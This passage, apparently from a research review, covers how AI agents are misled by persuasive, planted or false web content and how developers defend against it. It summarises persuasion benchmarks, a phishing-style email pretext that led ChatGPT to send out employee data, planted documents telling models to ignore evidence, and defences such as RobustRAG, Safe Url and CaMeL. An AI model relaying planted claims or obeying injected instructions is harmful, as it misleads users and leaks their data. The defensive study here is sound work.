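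The experiment probably overstates the harm, because its scoring doesn't distinguish reporting an offer from endorsing it. An assistant that mentioned an investment offer to warn the user about it would still fail. The experiment also included no accurate documents, so a model that passed on nothing would have got a perfect score. The scenarios were fictional, and developers have since replaced the models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent misleads its user.

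Schlichtkrull also found that larger models were not more sceptical. The smallest Llama 3.1 model relayed 78.3% of the documents and the largest relayed 95.0%. The evidence from other model families is weaker. Claude Opus 4 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by only two scenarios out of 60, while the smallest Gemma model did worse than the larger ones.

### Adding a refutation or a warning

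Schlichtkrull then repeated the test under three conditions, adding to the prompt a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of the source, or both. The table shows the share of documents that the models still passed on.

| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
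| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.0% | 20.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 models | 87.7% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.6% |

The source warning worked better than the refutation for every model. This may be because a disputed claim can still be worth reporting, but there is little reason to report a claim from a source that has just been flagged as untrustworthy.

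These figures are close to a best case for fact-checking. Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings, which were always correct and about the right document. The prompt also introduced them with the word "However", hinting that they should count against the document. A real agent would have to find such evidence itself, and some of it would be wrong. The experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a false refutation of a true document. Llama 3.1 8B, which rejected nearly everything once it had a refutation, might reject true documents just as readily.

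A general warning to be sceptical helped much less. With a basic prompt, Grok 3 relayed 91.7% of the documents. With the official instructions for the version on X, which include advice not to trust sources blindly, it relayed 65.0%. When Schlichtkrull deleted only that advice, the rate rose to just 70.0%, a difference of three scenarios. The advice had a larger effect when the model also had a refutation to consider, reducing the rate from about 34% to 23%.

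### A classification of traps

In *Attacks by Content*, false and one-sided documents form a single category. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Traps*, propose a wider classification. They work at Google DeepMind, and define a trap as content that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. Their six categories correspond to what the trap affects:

| Category | What it affects | Example |
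|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands hidden in a page's code |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Emotional or authoritative wording that skews a summary |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements planted in a document collection |
| Behavioural control | Action | Text that leads an agent to send out private data |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A fake financial report that sets off a wave of automated selling |
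| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | Output that wears down a reviewer's attention |

Franklin and colleagues divide semantic manipulation, the category closest to the subject here, into three kinds. The first is biased phrasing and framing, such as calling a product the industry standard. The second disguises a malicious request as something like a security exercise, so that a model checking the agent's work will approve it. In the third, descriptions of a model's personality spread online, return to the model through search or training, and lead it to behave as described.

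The paper classifies these traps but takes all of its success rates from other studies, many of which concern hidden commands or jailbreaks. The evidence on framing is mostly indirect. In one study it cites, shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. In another, models judged the same narrative differently when researchers changed the author's name. These results show that irrelevant context can affect a model, but not how often a misleading web page would succeed.

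The categories also don't match the boundary between instructions and information. The second kind of semantic manipulation contains an instruction, which a detector might find. False documents in a RAG collection, which may contain no instruction, belong to the "cognitive state" category instead. A developer who defended only against "semantic manipulation" would therefore miss many attacks that work through content.

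Franklin has described the evidence more confidently than the paper does. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes a post in which he wrote that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories more theoretical. It also notes that many categories have no standard benchmark, so nobody knows how well deployed agents would resist those traps.

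### Persuasion combined with instructions

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures persuasion against web agents, although its attacks also contain instructions. It tests agents on 18 ordinary tasks, such as reading a calendar entry, using copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The attack text is placed where an outsider could plausibly write it. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link that leads to another site.

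Every attack text combined one of psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion with one of five known techniques for manipulating language models. Testing all 35 combinations on the 18 tasks took 630 runs per model. Attacks succeeded in 948 of the 3,780 runs, about 25%.

| Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
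| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

Llama's low rate may be due more to limited ability than to caution, since it completed fewer than a quarter of its tasks even without an attack. These models are also no longer current.

Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the successful attacks. Since every principle appeared in 540 runs, its success rate follows from the same counts:

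| Principle | What the text appeals to | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | What other people do | 32% |
| Consistency | Keeping to an earlier commitment | 31% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 25% |
| Authority | An official or expert | 24% |
| Scarcity | Fear of missing out | 24% |
| Liking | Friendliness or flattery | 21% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 18% |

The ranking varied by model. Authority, for example, accounted for the most successes against DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

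The type of clickable element mattered much more than the principle. In a direct comparison on one email task, planted buttons succeeded 46% of the time against Claude Sonnet 3.7, and planted links succeeded 6% of the time. The results for GPT-OSS-120B were the same, and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 66% and 9%. Small changes that made the text refer to the user's task also raised the average success rate on one calendar task from 3.3% to 18.6%, though this came from only 35 attacks per model.

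Of the five manipulation techniques, openly telling the model to ignore its instructions worked least often, about 15% of the time, compared with about 30% for the three most successful. But every attack in the benchmark combines an instruction with a principle of persuasion, so the results can't show how much persuasion adds to a plain instruction.

OpenAI's example of an office email about a restructuring has the same mixture. The email contained ordinary tasks, such as finishing role descriptions and checking budgets, along with a request for an employee's name and address from another message in the mailbox. It falsely claimed authorisation and directed the assistant to submit these details to a "compliance validation system", which was really a way to send them outside the company.

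The 50% success rate comes from tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. That request was broad enough to make looking up an employee's details seem relevant. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, the result for other requests, or the success rate of the same instruction without the story around it. The result is therefore evidence that a believable pretext and an instruction can work together on a commercial product, but it doesn't show how often persuasion works by itself. OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

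### One sentence in a product description

Shopping experiments come closer to testing persuasion alone, because a seller's claim can influence a purchase without telling the agent to do anything. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents compare two product pages in a simulated shop and add one product to the cart. The researchers inserted a sentence below one product's title saying, for example, that it was a best seller, that experts recommended it or that shipping was free. They ran more than 80,000 trials using 50 pairs of products, ten sentences and 17 models.

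The table shows how many percentage points the sentence added to a product's chance of being chosen. For the second column, the researchers matched the two products' prices and ratings.

| Who chose | Ordinary pairs | Same price and rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
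| 30 people | 9.9 | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on everything they measured, but their results for the inserted sentences are more mixed. On the ordinary pairs, nine of the 17 models responded less than the people did. The largest effects come from the matched pairs, which the people never saw. It is also reasonable to let a recommendation decide between two products with the same price and rating.

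Some of the sentences described real benefits. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" had the second-largest effect, after a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. An agent that ignored a free second item would serve its user badly.

Stating the user's preferences in the prompt changed the results sharply. Telling the agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of an expert endorsement. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents nearly always chose the endorsed product, and price and ratings hardly mattered. A seller could easily exploit a user with that preference by inventing an endorsement.

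Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure the same kind of influence in money. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, add a sentence to one, and then raise that product's price. Let *S(g)* be the share of trials in which the model still chooses it when it costs a fraction *g* more. The sentence's price-equivalent is

the smallest *g* for which *S(g)* ≤ ½.

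For GPT-4o, a claim that a pair of headphones was the company's best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers, had a price-equivalent of 12.9%. The price of a $130 pair could therefore rise by about $17 before the model chose the other product half the time. The table gives the results for four other sentences about headphones.

| Model | Top seller with 100,000 customers | Recommended by audio experts | Only a few left | 9 in 10 buyers keep it |
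|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.0% | 1.6% | None | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the last column, the other product's description expressed the same fact by saying that one in ten buyers returned it, so any premium comes entirely from the wording. The other columns are harder to judge. If 100,000 people really bought the headphones, that is some evidence of quality, and paying extra may be sensible. The models also differ in how much price affects their choices, so a high figure can mean either that a sentence is persuasive or that the model gives little weight to price.

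The price test also helps interpret the matched pairs of Cherep and colleagues. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with only a few left 95% of the time, but a price difference of about 2% was enough to cancel this preference. Breaking a tie in a seller's favour does a buyer little harm compared with a 20% premium. Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of headphones and six of coffee machines, and the models made a single forced choice, so the exact percentages may not apply to a real shop.

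### Planted claims in public chatbots

People have also planted claims on the open web and watched chatbots repeat them. In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he describes how those systems then gave his claim to anyone who asked. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

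Germain told an interviewer in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his site gets little traffic. The page succeeded anyway, probably because nobody else had written about the subject, so a search returned nothing that contradicted him. Lily Ray, a search marketing specialist quoted by Futurism, thinks chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago.

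A later test fits this explanation. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers wrote about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

Planted claims can sometimes appear in AI answers even when they compete with extensive coverage of the same subject. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses ways to feed false information to AI systems. DuckDuckGo's AI summary once repeated a planted claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, even though few people receive more news coverage than he does.

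Chatbots did better in a broader test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They based their questions on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda is easier for chatbots to handle than a new hoax because journalists have often published a rebuttal that the chatbot can find. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, too, models rejected far more documents once they had a refutation.

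Chatbots can cost shoppers money by recommending false shops. The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites imitated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold counterfeits. When an answer included a risky site, the chatbot recommended it 57% of the time, made no comment 34% of the time and warned the shopper only 9% of the time.

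Smaller brands had the most trouble, perhaps because less is written about them that could contradict an impostor. The study doesn't establish that the scammers were trying to influence AI systems. A site built to deceive people can also deceive a chatbot, even if none of the site's text is addressed to chatbots.

### Why the border with marketing is contested

A best-seller label can shift an agent's choice by tens of percentage points, though the same label would not normally be called an attack on a human shopper. Marketers use the term "generative engine optimisation" (GEO) for writing web content so that AI systems will feature it. In the security press, *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) uses "GEO poisoning" for the hostile version, manipulating public web content to influence what AI systems answer. Marketers and attackers are both trying to get their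 own text into the answer.

Buecheler and colleagues accept persuasion that relies on true claims but not invented ones, and they treat every sentence in their experiment as true of the product. This rule is appealing because it protects honest sellers, but it permits a good deal of manipulation. The seller who writes that nine in ten buyers keep the headphones is telling the truth, yet GPT-4o would still let its user pay about 22% more than for identical headphones with a less flattering description. The rule would also permit the food-supplement page that leaves out two unfavourable trials. Enforcing it requires checking the facts, as Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge.

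Cherep and colleagues instead rely on purpose, describing their sentences as meant to influence an agent, not attack it. Franklin and colleagues also rely partly on purpose when they propose that the law distinguish deliberate traps from content that an agent merely misunderstands. A court may be able to establish what a website's owner intended, but an agent reading the page usually can't. Franklin and colleagues warn that traps are often "indistinguishable from benign persuasive language".

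Schlichtkrull's definition is broader than either of these. It covers biased and selective information as well as lies, and Schlichtkrull lists manipulative advertising among the techniques people already use on one another. Some lawful advertisements would therefore count as attacks by content. The definition makes sense for protecting users, who lose the same money whether or not the seller broke a rule, but less sense as a basis for blocking pages, since almost every seller presents products selectively.

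An agent could discount any text labelled as advertising, and *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites a study in which AI shopping agents did penalise products marked as sponsored. But this penalty gives sellers a reason to avoid the label and put their praise in the product description instead. The paper also cites evidence that an agent's treatment of sponsored listings depends on whom its instructions say it serves. A shop's own assistant and a customer's assistant may therefore treat the same listing differently, and each may be doing what its operator wants.

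Competition also pushes sellers to manipulate agents. Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier research in which a seller could gain by writing pages that led search assistants to promote its products and discredit its rivals'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all of their products less often. Each seller still had a reason to continue, although all would have been better off if everyone had stopped. *Advertising to Agents* compares the possible outcome to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of markets in which buyers can't judge quality. If agents choose software tools from a catalogue whose descriptions nobody can verify, they may no longer be able to use the descriptions to identify good tools.

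## Checking retrieved claims against other evidence

Schlichtkrull wants agents to check claims using methods from automated fact-checking, a field in which researchers try to build software that does the work of professional fact-checkers. Such an agent looks for other pages that confirm or contradict a claim, instead of trying to recognise a misleading page by its wording.

### A refund promise in five steps

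Schlichtkrull divides the work into five steps: choosing which claims to check, finding evidence, assessing the sources, deciding what to believe and explaining the decision. An agent might apply them as follows to the seller who charges £100 for a ticket and promises to refund £90 after three days, if a rival offers the same flight for £60.

The agent first decides which claims to check, because searches cost money and a page may make dozens of claims. Professional fact-checkers often start with the most harmful ones. An agent can accept or reject a claim without searching if little depends on it or the answer is obvious. It can ignore what the page says about legroom, but it needs to check the promised refund, because the refund determines which ticket is cheaper and the user loses money if the promise is false.

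The agent then looks for evidence elsewhere, such as accounts from earlier buyers. Schlichtkrull recommends databases of published fact-checks, since misleading claims often recur. Fact-checking researchers consider it cheating to use these in their own tests, because a new claim may not have been fact-checked yet, but an agent protecting its user has no reason to ignore them. Fact-checkers have probably never looked into a small ticket seller, so this agent would depend on reviews and complaints.

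Suppose a system finds five reviews praising a seller's prompt refunds, all on the seller's own site, and two complaints on an independent forum from people who never got their money. It has to consider who wrote each text and what they stood to gain. Schlichtkrull showed in earlier work that a system can run a second round of retrieval to collect evidence about a source's reliability, so it doesn't have to rely on the source's style.

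Judgements about sources can also be biased. Schlichtkrull cites research in which journalists rated claims by men as more credible than claims by women, and expects datasets built from journalists' work to contain the same bias. Political bias is harder to diagnose. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined the sources that two OpenAI models with web search cited when they checked political claims. Most of the sources had high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences. This leaning might come from the models or the search engine, but it might also reflect a correlation between reliability and political leaning among the available sources.

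In the fourth step, the agent decides. If *p* is the probability that the seller pays the refund, the ticket's expected price in pounds is

100 − 90*p*,

which is below £60 only if *p* is greater than 4/9, or about 44%. With two credible complaints and no independent confirmation, the agent should probably buy the £60 ticket. Schlichtkrull adds that agents need a defined behaviour for cases where the evidence conflicts or doesn't exist. Here, an agent that found nothing could simply treat the ticket as costing £100.

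Finally, the agent tells the user that it passed over a cheaper advertised offer and explains why. People tend to rely too much on AI decisions, and Schlichtkrull cites evidence that explanations reduce this overreliance if they are easy to understand. A user who has received refunds from this seller before could then overrule the agent.

Ready-made refutations and source warnings worked very well in Schlichtkrull's experiment, but a real agent depends on how accurately it can check claims itself.

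### How accurate automated fact-checking is

Schlichtkrull reports that the best systems correctly verify 60–65% of real-world claims. The figure comes from a contest described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), where the winning team scored 63%. A claim counted only if the system both reached the right verdict and retrieved good enough evidence, so the share of correct verdicts was higher than the score. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists two systems that got 72.4% and 75.2% of verdicts right on the contest's development set, regardless of the evidence they retrieved.

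There is no direct update of the 63% figure, because later tests changed the task or the scoring:

| Test | Best score | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 contest, text claims | 63% | One of four verdicts, with adequate evidence |
| 2025 contest, text claims | 33% | The same, with a new measure of evidence |
| 2026 contest, claims with images | 55% | One of four verdicts, with adequate evidence |
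| GPE benchmark, July 2026 | 54% | Exactly the right one of six labels |

The fall in scores in 2025 doesn't mean that fact-checking got worse. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the organisers replaced the method for scoring evidence and asked for systems built only on open models. The choice of method can change which system scores higher. In the results in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winner led another system by 0.33 to 0.20 under the new method but trailed it by 0.41 to 0.49 under the old one.

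*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 contest, in which the evidence supplied to the teams was meant to predate each claim. A correct verdict alone is weak evidence of skill here, because fact-checkers had refuted 78.1% of the test claims, and a program that always answered "refuted" would get that share right without reading anything.

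The last row of the table comes from *GPE*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on 638 claims about subjects such as politics, medicine and celebrities. The best method scored 53.9% using GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model. Many of its errors were small, such as rating a "true" claim "mostly true". With partial credit for near misses, the same system scored 84.7 out of 100.

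Accuracy is much higher when someone has already checked the claim. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, and scored them with F1 averaged over the site's six labels. Models without search or reasoning features scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50. When the researchers instead supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. This supports the advice to consult published fact-checks, but the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so a model only had to find the right summary and copy the label.

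New events are a harder test because a model's memory helps little with them, and DeVerna and colleagues did not test them separately. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered only 24 of 103 questions about recent facts without search. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that accuracy on fresh news with search ranged from 11% to 90%, depending on the system. Allowing seven searches instead of one raised accuracy by 4 to 64.5 percentage points.

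The questions in these benchmarks are about events that somebody has reported, but a charity founded the day after an earthquake may have no coverage. Schlichtkrull cites advice from the US Federal Trade Commission to find out who is behind a fundraising campaign and to search for other uses of its photographs. Current fact-checking systems are weak at both. Professional fact-checkers used an image search for 67.3% of the test claims in the 2026 contest.

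Checking also takes time. The winner of the 2025 contest needed 54 seconds per claim, so checking 20 claims one after another would take 18 minutes. Another leading system needed only 7 seconds per claim. More computation doesn't always improve accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, splitting a text into individual facts and checking each one used about 8,400 tokens per correct verdict and was right 46.2% of the time. A single overall judgement used 2,000 tokens per correct verdict and was right 52.7% of the time. An agent therefore saves the most time and computation by choosing carefully which claims to check.

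### When the evidence is false too

An attacker who plants a claim can also plant misleading evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave every method three documents per claim and replaced one, two or all three with planted ones. In one version, the planted documents contained an instruction to ignore the other evidence. In another, they were real documents with decisive facts altered, such as names, dates or quantities. The table compares a single judgement by GPT-5.4 with STEEL, a method that assesses the evidence in several stages.

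| Method | Planted documents | None | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | Contain an instruction | 50.2% | 40.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| STEEL | Contain an instruction | 53.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Single judgement | Contain altered facts | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| STEEL | Contain altered facts | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

STEEL resists the instructions because its stages can screen them out and the final decision doesn't use the raw documents. But an altered date gets through as ordinary evidence, and STEEL then does worse than the single judgement. This may be because it relies more on the documents, as the larger models did with altered laws in the study by Molfetta and colleagues.

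When all three documents are false, a method can rely only on the model's own knowledge, so the middle columns are a fairer test of how it weighs evidence. But they somewhat overstate the damage, because the scoring counts a shift to a neighbouring label as an error. With one altered document, STEEL's partial-credit score fell from 84.7 to 67.1, a smaller drop than in exact accuracy.

### Answering from each passage separately

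A RAG system normally gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once from each passage, without seeing the others, and a program then combines the answers.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question using ten retrieved passages, two of which an attacker has planted. Six of the honest passages lead the model to answer A, one leads it to answer B, and one doesn't address the question. The attacker's best move is to use both planted passages as votes for B.

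| | Answer A | Answer B | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight honest passages | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Two planted passages | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 1 |

A still wins. In general, *k′* planted passages can't change the result if the leading answer among the honest passages is ahead by more than *k′* votes. Here the lead is five and *k′* is two. If the honest passages had split four to three, the lead would have been one, and the two planted votes would have made B the winner by five to four.

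This guarantee doesn't depend on what the planted passages say, because each passage controls only one vote, whether it contains a command, an invented statistic or a false claim to authority. It also holds if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. RobustRAG can therefore limit persuasion without detecting it, which none of the filters described earlier can do.

Open questions are harder because the answers "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" don't match exactly. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answers, counting each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the common ones and has the model write a final answer from those alone. In the researchers' default setting, a keyword must appear in at least

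min(0.2*n*, 3)

answers, where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. If all ten did, the minimum is two. One planted passage can't get a false name past this minimum by itself, but two can. Protecting against two requires a higher minimum, which also removes more of the correct keywords.

Xiang and colleagues ran most of their tests with one planted passage out of ten. On 100 multiple-choice questions, the small model Mistral-7B answered 81% correctly without an attack, and the researchers could guarantee a correct answer on 71% whatever the planted passage said. On open questions, the keyword version scored 71% without an attack, and they could guarantee a correct answer on 38%.

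The guarantee describes the worst case, and the attacks Xiang and colleagues tried did less damage. One attack planted a false passage containing no instruction, which produced the attacker's answer on 80% of the open questions with ordinary RAG and 15% with the keyword version of RobustRAG. The slowdown was moderate, with RobustRAG taking between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. But a single passage could answer each of these questions, and they leave questions that combine facts from several passages to future work.

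The guarantee no longer holds when an attacker controls too many of the results. With five planted passages out of ten, the guaranteed accuracy was zero. Xiang and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to take over most of the top results of a good search engine. But the method counts each passage separately without checking whether the sources are independent, so someone who gets six websites into the top ten has six votes.

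The guarantee also does not ensure that honest sources are correct. If seven news sites repeat the same mistaken agency report, they outvote a single accurate page. Schlichtkrull notes that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together.

RobustRAG also gives little protection when only one page addresses the question. Suppose the agent asks how much of the fare the seller refunds, and nine of the ten passages don't mention this seller's refunds. The model answers "I don't know" for those nine, and the program leaves them out of the count, so *n* is 1. The minimum is then 0.2, which a single appearance meets, and the false promise gets through. The same would happen with the hot-dog championship that Germain invented if nobody else had written about it.

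### Rewarding a model for changing its mind correctly

Developers can also train the model itself to weigh arguments better. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions with known answers. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some meant to persuade and others to accept or resist the other side's argument, and the debate continued separately from each one. This produced a branching tree of conversations. A reply's score was

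1 if its own answer was correct, or 0 if not, plus the scores of all the replies that followed directly from it.

For example, the reply "I disagree" doesn't contain the correct answer, but it scores 2 if it leads to two replies that do before the debate ends. Giving in to the false claim and ending the debate scores 0. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each such pair, using equal numbers of cases where the model should resist and where it should accept. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind of case.

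The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The first column shows how often false arguments misled the model. The other two columns cover cases where the model was given a challenge to a correct answer or a correction of a wrong one.

| Training | Misled by false arguments | Right after a false challenge | Right after a valid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
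| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The model trained only to resist persuasion has the best result in the first column, but it accepted hardly any valid corrections, and some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. Kumar and Chopra's method, which removes source deference from a model's activations, still needs to be tested for these problems.

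Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined why a smaller model with the balanced training changed its answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time, while the confidence each side expressed had no significant effect. Ignoring a confident tone is an improvement, but a model that compares claims with what it already finds plausible will do best on subjects it knows. The experiments used conversations, so they don't measure how the trained models would treat a retrieved web page.

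### When the user's question contains the mistake

Sometimes the user introduces the false claim. Someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours has assumed that it does, and a search for pages similar to the question may return articles promoting it as a cure. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRM-RAG, a system designed to find pages that lead the model to the right answer even when the question assumes something false.

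In one study, a language model wrote five versions of each of about 10,000 questions with known answers. Some versions assumed something false, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?", and others added an irrelevant sentence. A second model then answered each version using one retrieved document at a time. A document's score was the share of the five versions that the second model answered correctly with it, so a document that led to four correct answers scored 0.8.

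Calculating this score for every search would be too slow, so Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, the Evidence Critic, to predict it. The critic reads the user's question together with each of the top 100 search results, then moves the documents with the highest predicted scores to the top. The table compares the critic with other ways of reordering the same results. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers in every case.

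| Method of reordering | Ordinary questions | Rewritten questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard relevance model | 46.1% | 40.9% | 210 ms |
| Relevance model trained on the rewritten questions | 54.3% | 48.0% | 210 ms |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 51.0% | About 20 s |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9% | 52.6% | 215 ms |

The rise from 40.9% to 52.6% overstates how much CoRM-RAG helps with mistaken premises, because accuracy on ordinary questions also rose by nearly eight points. The model in the second row is a better comparison because it learned from the same kind of data and did about as well on ordinary questions. CoRM-RAG beat it by 4.6 points on the rewritten questions, about a third of which contained a distraction and no false belief.

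CoRM-RAG can also decline to answer when even the best document has a low predicted score. When it skipped the 20% of rewritten questions it was least certain about, it answered 62% of the rest correctly. When it skipped half, its accuracy on the rest rose to 78%.

Liu and colleagues tested questions from mistaken users, but not pages an attacker had planted. The critic reads only the question and one document at a time, so it can't tell an honest refund offer from an identical fraudulent one any better than a filter can.

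## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Some false claims will get past both filters and fact-checking, so a developer can also limit the damage a misled agent can do.

OpenAI compares such an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers lie, for instance by saying that a refund never arrived, and a few make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some of these customers to succeed anyway. Software therefore limits how much the worker can refund to each customer and flags emails that may be phishing. If the limit is £50, even the most persuasive liar gets no more than that, and nobody has to work out who is lying. The total loss can still be large, since a hundred liars could take £5,000.

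OpenAI advises developers to put an agent under the controls that a person in the same job would need. It expects the most intelligent models to resist social engineering better than people do, but says using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

Source-and-sink analysis helps a developer decide where to put the limits, because an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent (the source) and a dangerous capability to exploit (the sink). In the attack that used an office email about a restructuring, the source was the mailbox and the sink was the ability to submit data to an outside address. An assistant that answers mail has to read what strangers send, so the developer can't remove the source and has to guard the sink.

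Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT are attempts to send private information from a conversation to a third party. Safe Url is meant to catch cases where the model complies. It checks the address the agent wants to open against an index of public web addresses, compiled by a crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. If the exact address is in the index, it existed independently of the conversation, so OpenAI considers it unlikely to contain the user's secrets and lets the agent open it. If it isn't, the system either blocks the address and tells the agent to try another way, or shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation.

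OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives a harmless example, a link to a car search whose address includes "London" because the user lives there. When a website asks OpenAI not to catalogue its pages, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to that site, even harmless ones.

Safe Url does not depend on why the model tries to open an address, so it works the same way whether the attacker used a command or a plausible lie. OpenAI applies the same check to searches and page visits by its research agent. Apps that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that detects unexpected communications and prompts the user for consent.

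### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), controls every action an agent takes. It develops an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

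1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but no retrieved text. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so an instruction in the email can't make it send or delete anything.
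4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. It also keeps track of anything the program derives from the address.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address fails the check, the system can ask the user.

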